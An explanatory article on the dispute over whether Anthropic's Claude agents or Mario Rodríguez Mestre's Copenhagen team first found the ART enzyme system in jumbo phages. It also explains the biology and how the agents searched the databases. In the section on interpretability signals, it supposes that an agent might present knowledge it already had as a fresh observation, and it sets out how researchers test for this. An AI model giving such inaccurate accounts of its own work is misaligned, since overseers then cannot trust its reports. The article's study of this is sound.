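# The dispute over who discovered the ART enzyme system: Mario Rodríguez Mestre and Anthropic

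## The dispute in brief and the biology behind it

ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases, is an enzyme system found in the genomes of very large viruses of bacteria. On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that its AI model Claude had discovered ART "with only high-level direction from our scientists". On 27 September The New York Times published an article challenging that account, which The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. The team had studied these enzymes for four years and regularly used Anthropic's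 models for the last three, but had not yet published its findings, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biologists had no access to records of that input.

Mestre accepts that the system exists but asks whether Claude found it through its own reasoning or with some help from his team's data. To judge this, a reader has to know what there was to find, because a biologist can know an enzyme well without noticing what lies next to it. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the agents flagged a repeating pattern around a known enzyme rather than finding a new DNA sequence, and that Anthropic said nobody had catalogued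 the pattern before.

### Phages, genes and the DNA between genes

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. It attaches to a cell, injects its DNA and uses the cell's machinery to make more phages, which usually burst the cell when they leave. Biologists measure genomes in base pairs, the paired chemical letters (A with T, C with G) that make up the DNA double strand. Most phage genomes have tens of thousands of base pairs. By convention, a phage with more than 200,000 is called a jumbo phage.

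Much of what jumbo phages carry has no known function. *Boreal and subarctic freshwaters harbour a diversity of jumbophages*, a survey of phages from northern waters, found that larger genomes contained a higher proportion of genes of unknown function. Some of the genes that biologists do understand help phages counter their hosts' defences. Certain bacteria respond to infection by cutting transfer RNAs, the small molecules that bring amino acids to the ribosomes, where proteins are made. *Jumbo Phages*, a comparison of many such genomes, describes phage enzymes that restore the missing letters and rejoin the pieces. A team led by Jennifer Doudna at Berkeley also found a CRISPR enzyme in huge phages, as Endpoints News reported in *A Jennifer Doudna-led team finds a new CRISPR enzyme*, although CRISPR is best known as a bacterial defence against phages. So when a system in a phage genome looks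 like a bacterial defence, the resemblance is weak evidence of whether it helps the bacterium or the phage.

A gene, in the usual sense, is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA and then translates into a protein. Copying starts at a promoter, a short sequence where the copying enzyme binds. The cell translates the RNA three letters at a time, adding one amino acid for each triplet, until it reaches a stop triplet. The run of triplets before the stop is called an open reading frame, and computer programs find protein-coding genes largely by looking for these frames.

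Plenty of DNA has a function but no reading frame. Cells copy some of it into non-coding RNA, such as transfer RNA, which folds up and works without being translated into protein. These stretches are harder to find by computer than protein-coding genes because the RNA's folded shape often matters more than its exact sequence. Two non-coding RNAs can therefore do the same job with quite different sequences.

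### Reverse transcriptases and the company they keep

Genetic information normally passes from DNA to RNA. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) defines a reverse transcriptase (RT) as an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme moves along an RNA strand, called the template, and adds the matching DNA letter to a growing chain for each RNA letter. The first DNA letter must attach to a primer, which is usually a short piece of DNA or RNA, though some bacterial RTs use one of their own amino acids.

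David Baltimore and Howard Temin discovered RTs in retroviruses, the group that includes HIV. Bacteria also have many RTs. Wilkinson, Li and colleagues count at least 42 families in one branch alone, still called the "Unknown Group". Wang, Yoneyama and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated RNA- and protein-templated synthesis of double-stranded DNA*, sort that branch into three classes. The Class 1 enzymes studied so far make DNA without an RNA or DNA template, Class 2 enzymes copy a neighbouring non-coding RNA, and Class 3 remains poorly understood. Several members of the branch protect bacteria against phages, and biologists call these defence-associated RTs, or DRTs.

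An RT on its own does little besides make DNA. For most RTs, the DNA sequence depends on the RNA being copied, and the DNA's effect on the cell depends on other molecules. In bacteria and phages, the sequences encoding this RNA and these other molecules often sit right beside the RT gene, so the cell can switch them on together and they travel together when DNA passes from one genome to another.

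Retrons are a well-understood example. As Tang, Žedaveinytė and colleagues (2025) explain in *Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, the retron's RT copies part of a non-coding RNA, producing an RNA-DNA hybrid that keeps a toxin inactive. Phage infection triggers events that alter or destroy the hybrid, which frees the toxin. The cell then dies before the phage can spread further, so the surrounding population survives. Biologists call this abortive infection.

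The DRT2 system has a similar end result but a stranger mechanism. In *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA*, Wilkinson, Li and colleagues (2024) describe moving a DRT2 system from the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* into *E. coli*. The system consists of a 280-letter non-coding RNA and a neighbouring gene for an RT. It reduced infection by the phage T5 by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, and it needed both the RNA and a working RT.

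During infection, the enzyme copies a 120-letter stretch of the RNA, jumps back to the beginning and copies it again. The resulting DNA repeats the same 120 letters, most often five times in the molecules that the team sequenced, and more than a hundred times in some of them. A single copy contains the two halves of a promoter, but they are in the wrong order and 91 letters apart, so they are unlikely to work. Where one copy meets the next, the halves are in the right order with 17 letters between them, which is the spacing of a strong bacterial promoter, so the cell can transcribe the repeats. The length of the repeat is divisible by three and it contains no stop codon, so translation continues from copy to copy and produces a long protein that halts growth. Wilkinson and colleagues checked this by introducing a stop codon into the RNA at seven different places. Each one abolished the defence,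 while changes at the same places that left the protein unaltered did not.

DRT2 is easy to confuse with ART because both involve an RT and tandem repeats, which are similar units that follow one another at regular intervals. But DRT2's repeats exist only in the DNA that the enzyme makes, whereas ART's are a permanent part of the phage genome. A group at Columbia University worked out the same DRT2 mechanism at around the same time. The review *Recent Advances in the Molecular Mechanisms of Bacterial Anti‐Phage Defence Systems* reports that this group found up to 40 repeats in a row. More than one group also reported on the related DRT9 system, so a second team arriving at the same result is not in itself suspicious in this field.

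The DRT9 work is perhaps the neatest demonstration of how much the neighbouring RNA matters. DRT9's enzyme repeatedly copies a short run of Us in the RNA (U is the RNA counterpart of T) into DNA chains that are almost entirely A and range from about a thousand to more than ten thousand letters long. When Tang and colleagues changed four of the Us to As and left the enzyme unaltered, it made mostly chains of T.

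Other systems also need a second protein. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* (Tang, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), which Mestre co-authored, describes DRT10, a system made up of an RT, a non-coding RNA and a partner protein. Removing the RNA or the partner's gene, or disabling the RT, ended the protection against phages. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar RT therefore has good reason to examine the DNA on either side of its gene.

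Phages have RTs too, and these need not be involved in defence. In some phages that infect *Bordetella*, the genus of the whooping cough bacterium, an RT helps to rewrite the gene for the protein that determines which cells the phage can enter. *Selective Isolation of Eggerthella lenta from Human Faeces* reports what looks like the same arrangement in viruses of a human gut bacterium: an RT gene, a possible accessory gene whose product binds to the RT, and a stretch of about 130 letters that also occurs inside the target gene. Phage RTs with a partner and a repeat were therefore known before ART, and the unusual part of ART was its long array.

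### What "CRISPR-like repeats" means

A CRISPR array is a stretch of bacterial DNA in which a short sequence, the repeat, recurs nearly unchanged at regular intervals. Between the repeats are sequences called spacers, which all differ from one another. Repeats and spacers are each typically around thirty letters long. Many spacers match pieces of phage DNA because the bacterium stores fragments of invaders' DNA as new spacers, so the array is in effect a record of past infections.

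To use the record, the cell copies the array into one long RNA and cuts it into short ones, each with a single spacer. A short RNA joins a Cas protein, the product of one of the *cas* genes that usually lie near the array. If a phage with a matching sequence enters the cell, the RNA pairs with that sequence letter by letter. The match activates the Cas protein, which often cuts the phage's genetic material. Rockefeller University's *Researchers find CRISPR is capable of even more than we thought* describes this as the common scheme of all six types of CRISPR system. CRISPR became so useful in the laboratory because the RNA determines where the protein cuts. Biologists know how RNA pairs with its target, so they can send the same protein to a new place by writing a new RNA. MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* makes this point about guided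 enzymes in general.

Some CRISPR systems include an RT, which lets the bacterium take spacers from a phage's RNA as well as its DNA. An RT gene beside an array of repeats could therefore belong to a known CRISPR system, and the quickest check is to look for *cas* genes nearby. ART has none, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026).

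ART is "CRISPR-like" in that a short repeat recurs at even intervals beside the gene for an enzyme, and the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. The phrase does not imply that those RNAs guide the enzyme to a target, or that ART is a new gene-editing tool. As Constantin notes, Anthropic's preprint had not yet shown that the enzyme works on the RNAs, or even that it is active.

### Genome mining and AI agents

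Biologists have sequenced far more DNA than anyone has examined. Genome mining means searching these sequences for genes or systems that nobody has described. It generally starts with a program that translates the reading frames in a database into protein sequences and groups similar ones into clusters, so that one representative can stand for hundreds or thousands of near-copies. Even so, the database that Anthropic used holds 1.9 billion clusters.

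The searcher then takes a protein of known type, such as an RT, and looks for clusters with a similar sequence. The Innovative Genomics Institute, Doudna's institute in California, describes this as the typical way to look for new CRISPR systems. This method misses distant relatives whose sequences have become too different. A protein's shape tends to change more slowly than its sequence, and a team at the institute found previously unidentified members of one CRISPR enzyme family, Cas13, by comparing structures that the AI program AlphaFold2 had predicted.

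A list of hits gives little information about what the proteins do, so the next step is to look at the neighbouring genes. If the same unknown gene sits beside the same kind of RT in many distantly related genomes, chance is a poor explanation, because bacterial and phage genomes shuffle their genes quickly. The surroundings can also hint at a function. The DRT10 paper picked out its enzyme because the gene often lay in "defence islands", regions where bacteria keep many anti-phage systems together. A protein search cannot detect a non-coding RNA or an array of repeats, because neither encodes a protein, so finding them requires a search of the raw DNA around the gene.

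Software can do a large part of this, but an expert usually reviews the hits. An apparent gene may be a broken remnant. Repeats are common in DNA of all kinds, and the programs that assemble genomes from short fragments handle them badly. An apparently new system may already have been published under another name. Software also sometimes sets aside the sequences that matter. In the DRT9 study, Tang and colleagues found the enzyme's product, long runs of A and T, only when they searched by hand through the sequences that did not match the reference genome. An expert review can establish that a system is absent from the published record, but it cannot rule out that another laboratory has the same system in an unpublished draft.

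An AI agent is a copy of an AI model that works through a task by itself, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. A person gives it the task and a set of tools, such as database searches and the ability to run code. Anthropic describes one such system, Biomni, a Stanford University platform that gives a Claude-powered biology agent hundreds of software tools, packages and data sets.

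## 2020 to summer 2026: what Mestre and others already knew

Mestre had been classifying bacterial RTs for years before Anthropic set its agents to search for them. Other laboratories still use categories from two of his papers, published in 2020 and 2022, for large parts of the family. He and his colleagues built those categories by examining each RT along with the genes and RNAs beside it, the same kind of analysis that later revealed ART.

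### The published classifications

The 2020 paper dealt with retrons, the defence systems in which an RT makes an RNA-DNA hybrid that keeps a toxin inactive. Biologists first noticed retrons because certain soil and gut bacteria contained an odd kind of DNA, whose purpose was unknown for a long time. *Landscape of retron diversity across the SPIRE microbial metagenome resource*, a survey from September 2026, recounts this history and describes how Mestre and his colleagues classified retrons. They took 1,928 reference sequences from a wide range of bacteria and worked out from the RTs how the retrons were related. They then compared the structure of the non-coding RNA and the accessory proteins that went with each RT, and arrived at 13 types, numbered I to XIII.

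Retrons of the same type share an RNA structure and tend to have the same sorts of accessory protein. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar retron RT can therefore place it on the family tree and predict what lies beside it in the genome. The 2026 survey builds on this scheme. It searched SPIRE, a collection of DNA from whole microbial communities, and reported candidate lineages that resemble type XI but appear to be new.

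In June 2022, Mestre, Feng Zhang, Toro and several co-authors published a similar survey of the "Unknown Group" and its close relatives, the Abi RTs, named for abortive infection. They distinguished 42 groups, the same number that Wilkinson and colleagues give as a minimum for the branch. Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, later reviewed Anthropic's preprint, so at least one of the outside experts Anthropic turned to had worked with Mestre on RTs.

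The three classes in the previous section come from the 2022 survey. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Non-coding RNA mediates the defense-associated reverse transcriptase (DRT) anti-phage oligomerization transition* that the classes reflect how the proteins are built. Class 1 enzymes combine the RT with a string of helical segments called HEAT-like repeats, which are repeats in the protein, not in DNA. Class 2 enzymes consist of an RT alone. Class 3 enzymes usually have a second domain that resembles another kind of enzyme, either a nitrilase or a phosphohydrolase. Most groups in the branch have no non-coding RNA. The few that have one include group 2, now better known as DRT2, and group 28, now DRT9.

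Han and colleagues then studied DRT9 and found that its RNA, which contains the run of Us that the enzyme copies, also helps hold several copies of the enzyme together. When they changed a single letter at a point where two of the RNAs pair, the assembly came apart, the enzyme stopped making DNA, and the bacteria lost their protection against phages.

Class 3 took longer to understand. Neville, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Semirandom DNA adducts regulate a filamentous defense-associated reverse transcriptase*, placed 31 of the families on a tree with retrons and found that Class 3 formed its own branch. In their tests, DRT1, a Class 3 enzyme with a nitrilase domain, and two of its relatives made DNA without any RNA to copy. DRT1 attaches the first nucleotide of the DNA to one of its own amino acids. Replacing that amino acid abolished the protection against phages, as did disabling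 the RT or the nitrilase domain, while replacing either of the amino acid's neighbours had no effect.

Class 1 enzymes also make DNA without a template, so Mestre's classes are a better guide to how an enzyme is built than to what it does. This is a minor limitation, because the scheme is based mostly on sequences. Biologists can classify RTs long before they know what the enzymes are for, and they still do not know what ART is for. The catalogue is not Mestre's work alone, since Neville and colleagues credit several research teams with identifying the "dozens" of families in the branch.

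These papers make it plausible that Mestre would have examined the DNA around a new phage RT and recognised an unusual array, but they are not evidence that he did. He describes his work on the jumbo-phage enzymes as unpublished, so evidence that he found ART has to come from other material.

### The jumbotrons

Public knowledge of that material comes mainly from what Mestre told two news organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) relays his account to The New York Times. He said he first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022 and that his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He also said, "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago". The interview appeared on 27 September 2026, so if he is right, the team knew of the repeats by late September 2025. Anthropic formed its life-sciences research group at least about half a year later,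 in spring 2026.

"More than one year" gives only the latest possible date for when the team saw the repeats. The team may have seen them in 2022, when it first looked at one of the genomes, or in 2025, after three years of work with the enzymes. If the team didn't see them until 2025, then even specialists worked with the enzyme for years without noticing the array, and Anthropic would have good reason to treat the array as a separate discovery. But the array may have been fairly obvious to anyone who looked at the right stretch of DNA if the team saw it in 2022.

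Mestre made a stronger claim to CNN in an article of 8 October. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he said that his work and Anthropic's describe the same viral signatures, and that the overlap went beyond two groups studying similar proteins. "It is essentially the same finding," he said. His unpublished material included analyses of the systems and drafts of his dissertation, which he kept on a private Claude account.

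These statements differ in how much prior knowledge they imply. A team could study the same enzymes for four years and know only about the RT, which was already public. A team aware of the repeats would also know about the array. To have made essentially the same finding, it would also need to have noticed the partner gene and realised that the three parts belong together. A team could see the repeats without taking that last step, because repeats in a single phage genome may not look unusual. The remarks that Bot Mutiny and Recul quote mention the repeats but not the partner gene. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* reports Mestre as saying that his team "had already discovered this particular pattern", which is a stronger claim than being aware of some repeats.

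Anyone can check Mestre's papers and their dates, but he is the only source for the 2022 date of the first encounter, the nickname, the date for the repeats and the contents of the drafts. Recul points out that outsiders cannot yet compare his evidence with Anthropic's. There is some reason to believe him. His colleagues or the stored files could contradict the year, the nickname or the kind of document he describes, so the story would be risky to invent. The evidence for how closely the old work matches the new is weaker, because Mestre made the comparison after reading Anthropic's announcement. A half-understood observation can look much more complete once somebody else has published the explanation or, in this case, the full list of parts.

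### Mestre's position at Copenhagen

Sources describe Mestre's connection with the University of Copenhagen differently. In a December 2025 copy of his Bluesky profile, Mestre calls himself "PhDoing at University of Copenhagen" and lists mobile genetic elements, CRISPR and defence systems as his interests. A photo caption in The Irish Times in September 2026 calls him an expert at the university. Recul, drawing on CNN, writes that he used Claude extensively while completing a doctorate there. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), a Turkish report of 16 October from the Anadolu news agency, still calls him a University of Copenhagen biologist.

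These descriptions are compatible. Mestre was a doctoral student at Copenhagen in December 2025, and journalists may have kept using that affiliation whether or not he had finished by the following autumn. It is less clear when he began the doctorate, or whether the jumbotron work was part of it from 2022 on.

Mestre's academic status matters mainly because it affects the evidence. A submitted dissertation is dated and has been read by examiners, so it could establish what he knew by then. A draft is harder to use as evidence because its author can revise it at any time, and only saved versions show what it contained earlier.

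Mestre was also still publishing on RTs with other groups. The DRT10 preprint he co-authored came out on 17 October 2025, and he reposted the announcement. According to him, the team had by then known about the jumbo-phage repeats for at least a few weeks.

### What other biologists knew

*An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that the enzyme itself, the RT, "had been identified in previous studies", and that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the accessory protein encoded by the partner gene. So Anthropic and Mestre agree that the RT was public knowledge before 2026, but they disagree about whether anyone had noticed the array and the protein.

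An RT can easily be in a public catalogue without anyone having looked at the DNA around it. *Identification and classification of reverse transcriptases in bacterial genomes and metagenomes*, published in December 2021, describes myRT, a program that finds probable RTs and assigns them to classes. The researchers ran it on every complete and draft bacterial genome then available to them. It found at least one probable RT in 8,244 of 20,036 complete genomes and 118,841 of 262,497 drafts, over 40 per cent in each case. About 65 per cent of the RTs belonged to group II introns, pieces of DNA that use an RT to copy themselves elsewhere, and about 12 per cent belonged to retrons. The researchers put the whole collection on a public web server.

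A catalogue of bacterial genomes would include an enzyme from a jumbo phage only if the phage's DNA had been sequenced along with the bacterium's, for instance because the phage had inserted itself into the host's chromosome. Even so, the catalogue illustrates how much automated surveys leave out. For some RTs, the server also uses two other programs to describe the surrounding DNA. One looks for CRISPR systems, and the other looks for the kind of arrangement that rewrites a gene in *Bordetella* phages. A different kind of array, with no *cas* genes nearby, would fit neither category.

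Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic argue in their technical report on ART, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that conventional searches sort their hits by features chosen in advance and so miss anything odd outside those features. Human experts can spot such oddities, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that many discoveries began that way. But sequence databases now double in size every four years, and experts cannot inspect everything in them.

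That is a reasonable argument for using AI agents, but it also makes Mestre's account more believable. A few people who already have a jumbo-phage RT and are curious about it can find ART by looking at the neighboring DNA, without searching a whole database, and Mestre's team says it spent four years on these enzymes. The agents' advantage was that they found the right enzyme among a vast number of others without a prior special interest in it.

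Biologists also had better tools for finding unusual RTs than in 2021. In November 2024 Mestre reposted the release announcement for Gaia, a search tool that uses a protein's genomic context as well as its sequence and structure. With such tools available to everyone, it would not be surprising if several groups had come across the same RTs.

Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, suggested that other researchers already knew, telling The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems." Bot Mutiny, which relays the remark, gives no further detail, so it is unclear which systems he meant. He may have meant RTs in jumbo phages, which Anthropic had already conceded were known. If he meant RTs with a partner gene and a long array, then several laboratories knew about ART and had not published it.

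The second reading would make it more likely that Mestre's team had really seen the array, since others had too. But it would also weaken his case by suggesting that any careful searcher would find the array, so Claude would have had less need of his data. Shipman did not say who knew, or since when, so the remark is best taken as a sign that the field was less surprised than Anthropic's announcement implied.

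TechCrunch reported, according to Bot Mutiny, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged a Stanford team had previously found a system "in some ways similar to the one Claude found". In the remark as relayed, he neither names the system nor explains the similarity. The description is too loose to identify it, since several known systems, including DRT2 and DRT10, resemble ART in some way.

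Yoon and colleagues define ART more narrowly, as a family of jumbo-phage RTs, each with its own partner gene and an array of units about 200 letters long. The Stanford system probably shares only some of these features, since Amodei called the two similar only "in some ways". In that case, ART is still a separate system, but a less isolated one. If the Stanford system had all of the features, the agents would have rediscovered a known family. Either way, Mestre's claim is a separate matter, because it concerns the very enzymes and repeats that Anthropic described.

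## Spring to September 2026: how Anthropic's agents searched the DNA databases

In spring 2026, Anthropic formed the group that found ART, to see whether general AI models could speed up the kind of discovery that starts when a scientist notices something odd. The announcement gives famous examples. Biologists found restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific short sequences, in bacterial immune systems, and later used them to splice genes from one organism into another. They found the enzyme used in PCR, the DNA-copying method in many diagnostic tests, in a bacterium from a Yellowstone hot spring. They first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. Anthropic wanted Claude to search DNA data for similar oddities and suggest possible functions for the group to test by experiment.

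### The laboratory and the six authors

The group has its own laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Recul reports that the lab works only at the two lowest biosafety levels and with no pathogens that infect humans. Anthropic had previously used outside firms for at least some of its bench work. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), published five weeks before the ART announcement, describes a project in which Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins. Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs and confirmed that Claude had succeeded with 14 of the targets.

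With the new laboratory, a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. Its biologists can therefore pass on what they know both through Claude's training and through the instructions for a particular task. An account of the search alone would cover only the instructions.

Six people signed the technical report: Peter Yoon, Januka Athukoralage, Emmanuel Ameisen, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Nicholas Perry and Matthew Durrant. According to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of them are senior molecular biologists. Their earlier work is close to the subject. Yoon was first author of the study that found new Cas13 enzymes by comparing predicted protein structures. Athukoralage studied enzymes that microbes and viruses use to switch off one type of CRISPR defence. Ameisen works on interpretability, the study of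 what goes on inside AI models, and Kauderer-Abrams leads Anthropic's life-sciences work.

Durrant and Perry were joint first authors, and Athukoralage a co-author, of a 2024 paper from the Arc Institute in California on what the team called bridge RNAs. These come from a family of "jumping genes", stretches of bacterial DNA that move around the genome with the help of an enzyme. Biologists already knew about the enzyme, but the Arc team found that non-coding DNA at one end of the jumping gene produces an RNA with two loops, one matching the DNA that moves and the other matching its destination. The team could redirect the enzyme by rewriting the loops.

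ART is broadly the same sort of find, a known enzyme with something overlooked in the non-coding DNA beside it. Half of the paper's authors had therefore worked on a similar discovery before they set Claude to look for one. They would have known what to ask for and were well placed to recognise a good answer, though this doesn't show that they told the agents where to look.

### The brief

Yoon and colleagues describe genome mining as a cycle of collecting, classifying and investigating sequences. They reasoned that a model able to write code and complete long tasks could run the whole cycle, and asked whether it might also notice oddities that conventional searches miss. They tested this on RTs, a widespread family that laboratories use for jobs ranging from copying RNA into DNA for analysis to editing genomes.

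The team gave Claude a single research brief, which Constantin summarises as finding new RT systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes it as a prompt to search DNA sequences on a large scale for new RTs worth attention. Neither summary mentions repeats, jumbo phages or CRISPR. If the brief was equally general, Claude largely chose what to examine more closely.

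A single brief can still contain a lot of human knowledge. The initial prompt in the protein-design project was roughly 30,000 tokens long, which is something like 20,000 words of ordinary English. Claude also had internet access, a collection of papers on protein design and specialised software. Staff gave no further scientific or technical guidance after the start. Anthropic called this "minimal human involvement", which a footnote defines as approving certain requests, fixing infrastructure and ordering the finished designs for testing.

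By that definition, a project can count as involving people very little even if it begins with a long set of expert instructions. The ART brief set a broader task and may have been much shorter. "One prompt" means only that people gave no more instructions once the search began, so judging how much they contributed before then requires reading the prompt.

### From 1.9 billion clusters to 19 reports

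The agents were instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run programs, and used the model Claude Mythos 5. One agent planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed the work. Agents could also open new tasks during the search, so nobody had to plan all of it in advance. According to Constantin, the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input.

The agents first recovered about 200,000 clusters of RTs from the database. They then scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes. Finally they wrote up 19 finds as reports for people to review, which is one report for every 188 candidate families. News reports based on the announcement give rounder numbers. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), for instance, has 3,500 candidate systems narrowed to 20. The main differences are these:

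| Measure | Exact figure, as given by Constantin | Rounded figure in other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 949 sessions | about 950 agents |
| Running time | 21.5 hours | 21 hours |
| Tokens | 215.6 million | about 210 million |
| Candidates | 3,564 partner families | 3,500 candidate systems |
| Results for people to review | 19 reports | 20 systems |

Most of the rounding is harmless, but two of the changes affect how the search appears to have worked. One is the change from sessions to agents. 张 describes about 950 agents working in parallel for 21 hours, which sounds as if they all started and finished together. But many of the sessions were probably much shorter and ran one after another, since agents kept opening new tasks. The average session used about 227,000 tokens, which over 21.5 hours would be about three tokens a second. That is very slow for a model of this kind, even allowing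 for time spent waiting for other programs to finish.

The 3,564 candidates are partner families, which are groups of similar genes found near RTs. The agents found them in a second search, through the RTs' neighbouring genes. The rounded version also changes this part of the account, describing the candidates as 3,500 systems sifted from the 200,000 RTs. Bacterial RTs often work with a partner protein, as Yoon and colleagues note, so looking for partner genes was a sensible use of existing knowledge, whether the idea came from the brief or from the agents.

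The RT and its partner genes were less surprising finds than the array. The RT was already public, and a search that scores partner families is designed to find partner genes. A protein search cannot detect the array, so an agent had to go back to the DNA to see it.

The model had roughly one token for every nine clusters in the database, far too few even to list them. Conventional programs must have done most of the searching, with the agents choosing the programs, running them and interpreting the results. Even if divided among only the 200,000 RT clusters, the tokens come to about 1,100 each, and they also had to cover the planning, the code and the reviews. The agents could read raw DNA in only a small number of cases, so choosing those cases was an important part of the work.

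An outside laboratory would have found it hard to repeat the search with the same model. In August, Anthropic said that it was blocking life-science research tasks in its most capable model and hoped to open an access programme for scientists. Any biologist with the sequence can still check that an array is there once somebody has pointed it out.

### How one agent noticed the repeats

Constantin says that ART came from a side path, when an agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual RT, rather than directly from the scoring. Yoon and colleagues list ART "among the top candidates". Both accounts can be true if the agent came across the array while working on something else and the system then compared well with the other candidates.

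The agent read the DNA as text, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T. An ART array has between 3 and 21 copies of a repeat about 200 letters long, so even the longest is only around 4,200 letters, which a model can read at once. According to Recul, the agent wrote that the DNA was "spectacular" and that it could see a tandem repeat array "by eye". Biologists use that phrase when they spot a pattern by looking at a sequence instead of running a program to find it. Here it means that the agent recognised the repeats while reading.

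The agent then counted the repeats, compared the system with known ones and searched the literature before filing its report. Counting the repeats shows whether the array is regular or just a few similar stretches that happen to lie close together. The comparison should show whether the RT belongs to a known system, for example a CRISPR system or one of the gene-rewriting systems of *Bordetella* phages. The literature search checks whether somebody has already published the system.

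A careful biologist would make the same checks, which depend on earlier research. The published catalogues of bacterial RTs, which Mestre helped to build, are the obvious reference for deciding whether an RT system is new. An agent could use those catalogues, as other researchers do, without having seen his private files.

The sequence of steps is good evidence that the agent did more than list hits for someone else to interpret. It investigated further because of the repeats, although the published summaries of its brief include no instruction to look for them. This is the strongest part of Anthropic's case for autonomy. Standard programs can easily find tandem repeats when instructed to, so the harder part was noticing that these repeats, beside this gene, were worth investigating.

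### The signals inside Mythos 5

A transcript contains what an agent wrote and which tools it used, but a model's account of its own reasons can be inaccurate. If an agent had somehow learnt about the array beforehand, it might still describe it as something it had just seen. Yoon and colleagues therefore also looked inside the model.

When a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to break these lists into separate signals that each respond to something recognisable, such as the mention of a city or the approaching end of a quotation. Yoon and colleagues report that Mythos 5 has signals that respond to repeated DNA, and they attribute the agent's recognition of the ART repeats to these signals.

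Researchers generally need more than one kind of test to establish a link like this. They can give the model DNA with repeats, then the same letters shuffled, and check whether the signal is strong for the first and weak for the second. If it is, the signal is correlated with repeats, but it might be a by-product that doesn't affect what the model does next. To find out, they suppress the signal while the model is reading and check whether the model stops remarking on the repeats. The second test is the one that would justify the word "attributable", because the word implies causation.

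Sensitivity to repetition is unsurprising in a language model. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next again. Models develop these heads by training on ordinary text, so a model can acquire a general ability to detect repeats without having read anything about jumbo phages, though the signals in Mythos 5 may work differently.

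The result makes Anthropic's account more believable in one respect. It is evidence that the agent was responding to the letters in front of it when it wrote about a repeat array, and not simply reciting a finished description of ART from memory.

But the result does not rule out weaker kinds of influence. The signals do not show why the agent opened that stretch of DNA, or why it considered the repeats important. A model that already vaguely associated jumbo-phage RTs with interesting surroundings might have looked there first, and its repeat signals would then have responded in the same way. A hint in the brief could have had the same effect.

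Anthropic's scientists had dealt with a similar problem in the protein-design project. Most of the 15 targets were well-studied proteins, so Claude might have known of earlier successes from its training data or found them online. Anthropic therefore added two targets from recent competitions and required Claude to check that its designs were original. The same control isn't possible for a one-off discovery, because nobody can choose in advance a system that is certain to be absent from the training data. The closest substitute would be to search the training data for ART afterwards, or to repeat the database search with a model trained before anyone had written about the array.

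### Who did what

People chose RTs as the test case, wrote the brief, and gave the agents an environment where they could run programs and start further tasks. Claude's agents then did the search over 21.5 hours, collecting the RTs, scoring the partner families, reading some of the DNA, checking each other's work and writing the reports.

People then took over again, reviewing the 19 reports and directing the later analysis. Human scientists did the laboratory work, which showed that phage-infected bacteria copy the array into a set of short RNAs. 张 reports that, by Anthropic's account, the AI searched the data, screened candidates and organised hypotheses, while people did the experiments.

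Recul gives a shorter version, in which Anthropic limits its own part to the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. This leaves out the review in between, when someone had to decide which reports to pursue. How much credit that decision deserves depends on the other 18 reports. If the agents had already marked ART as the best, the reviewers only had to agree. If the agents were equally enthusiastic in every report and most of the reports led nowhere, picking out ART required expertise. The agent's "spectacular" is some evidence that it rated the find highly, but the word is informative only if the other agents used it sparingly.

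Claude could find the system without a laboratory because the array and the partner gene were visible in the DNA sequence before anyone did an experiment. But an array in a sequence might do nothing, and it took data from real infections to establish that the phage uses this one. One can reasonably say that Claude found the system and that people showed it to be active. Some of the disagreement about Anthropic's wording is over whether "discovery" means only finding the system or also showing that it is active, which is partly a matter of taste.

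### How Anthropic described the result

Anthropic and its staff described the result in several ways, some easier to defend than others. In its announcement, Anthropic claimed that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists", which allows for some human involvement but makes it sound small. Recul reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote of a "Claude-led discovery". This phrase is more cautious because it leaves room for a good deal of work by others.

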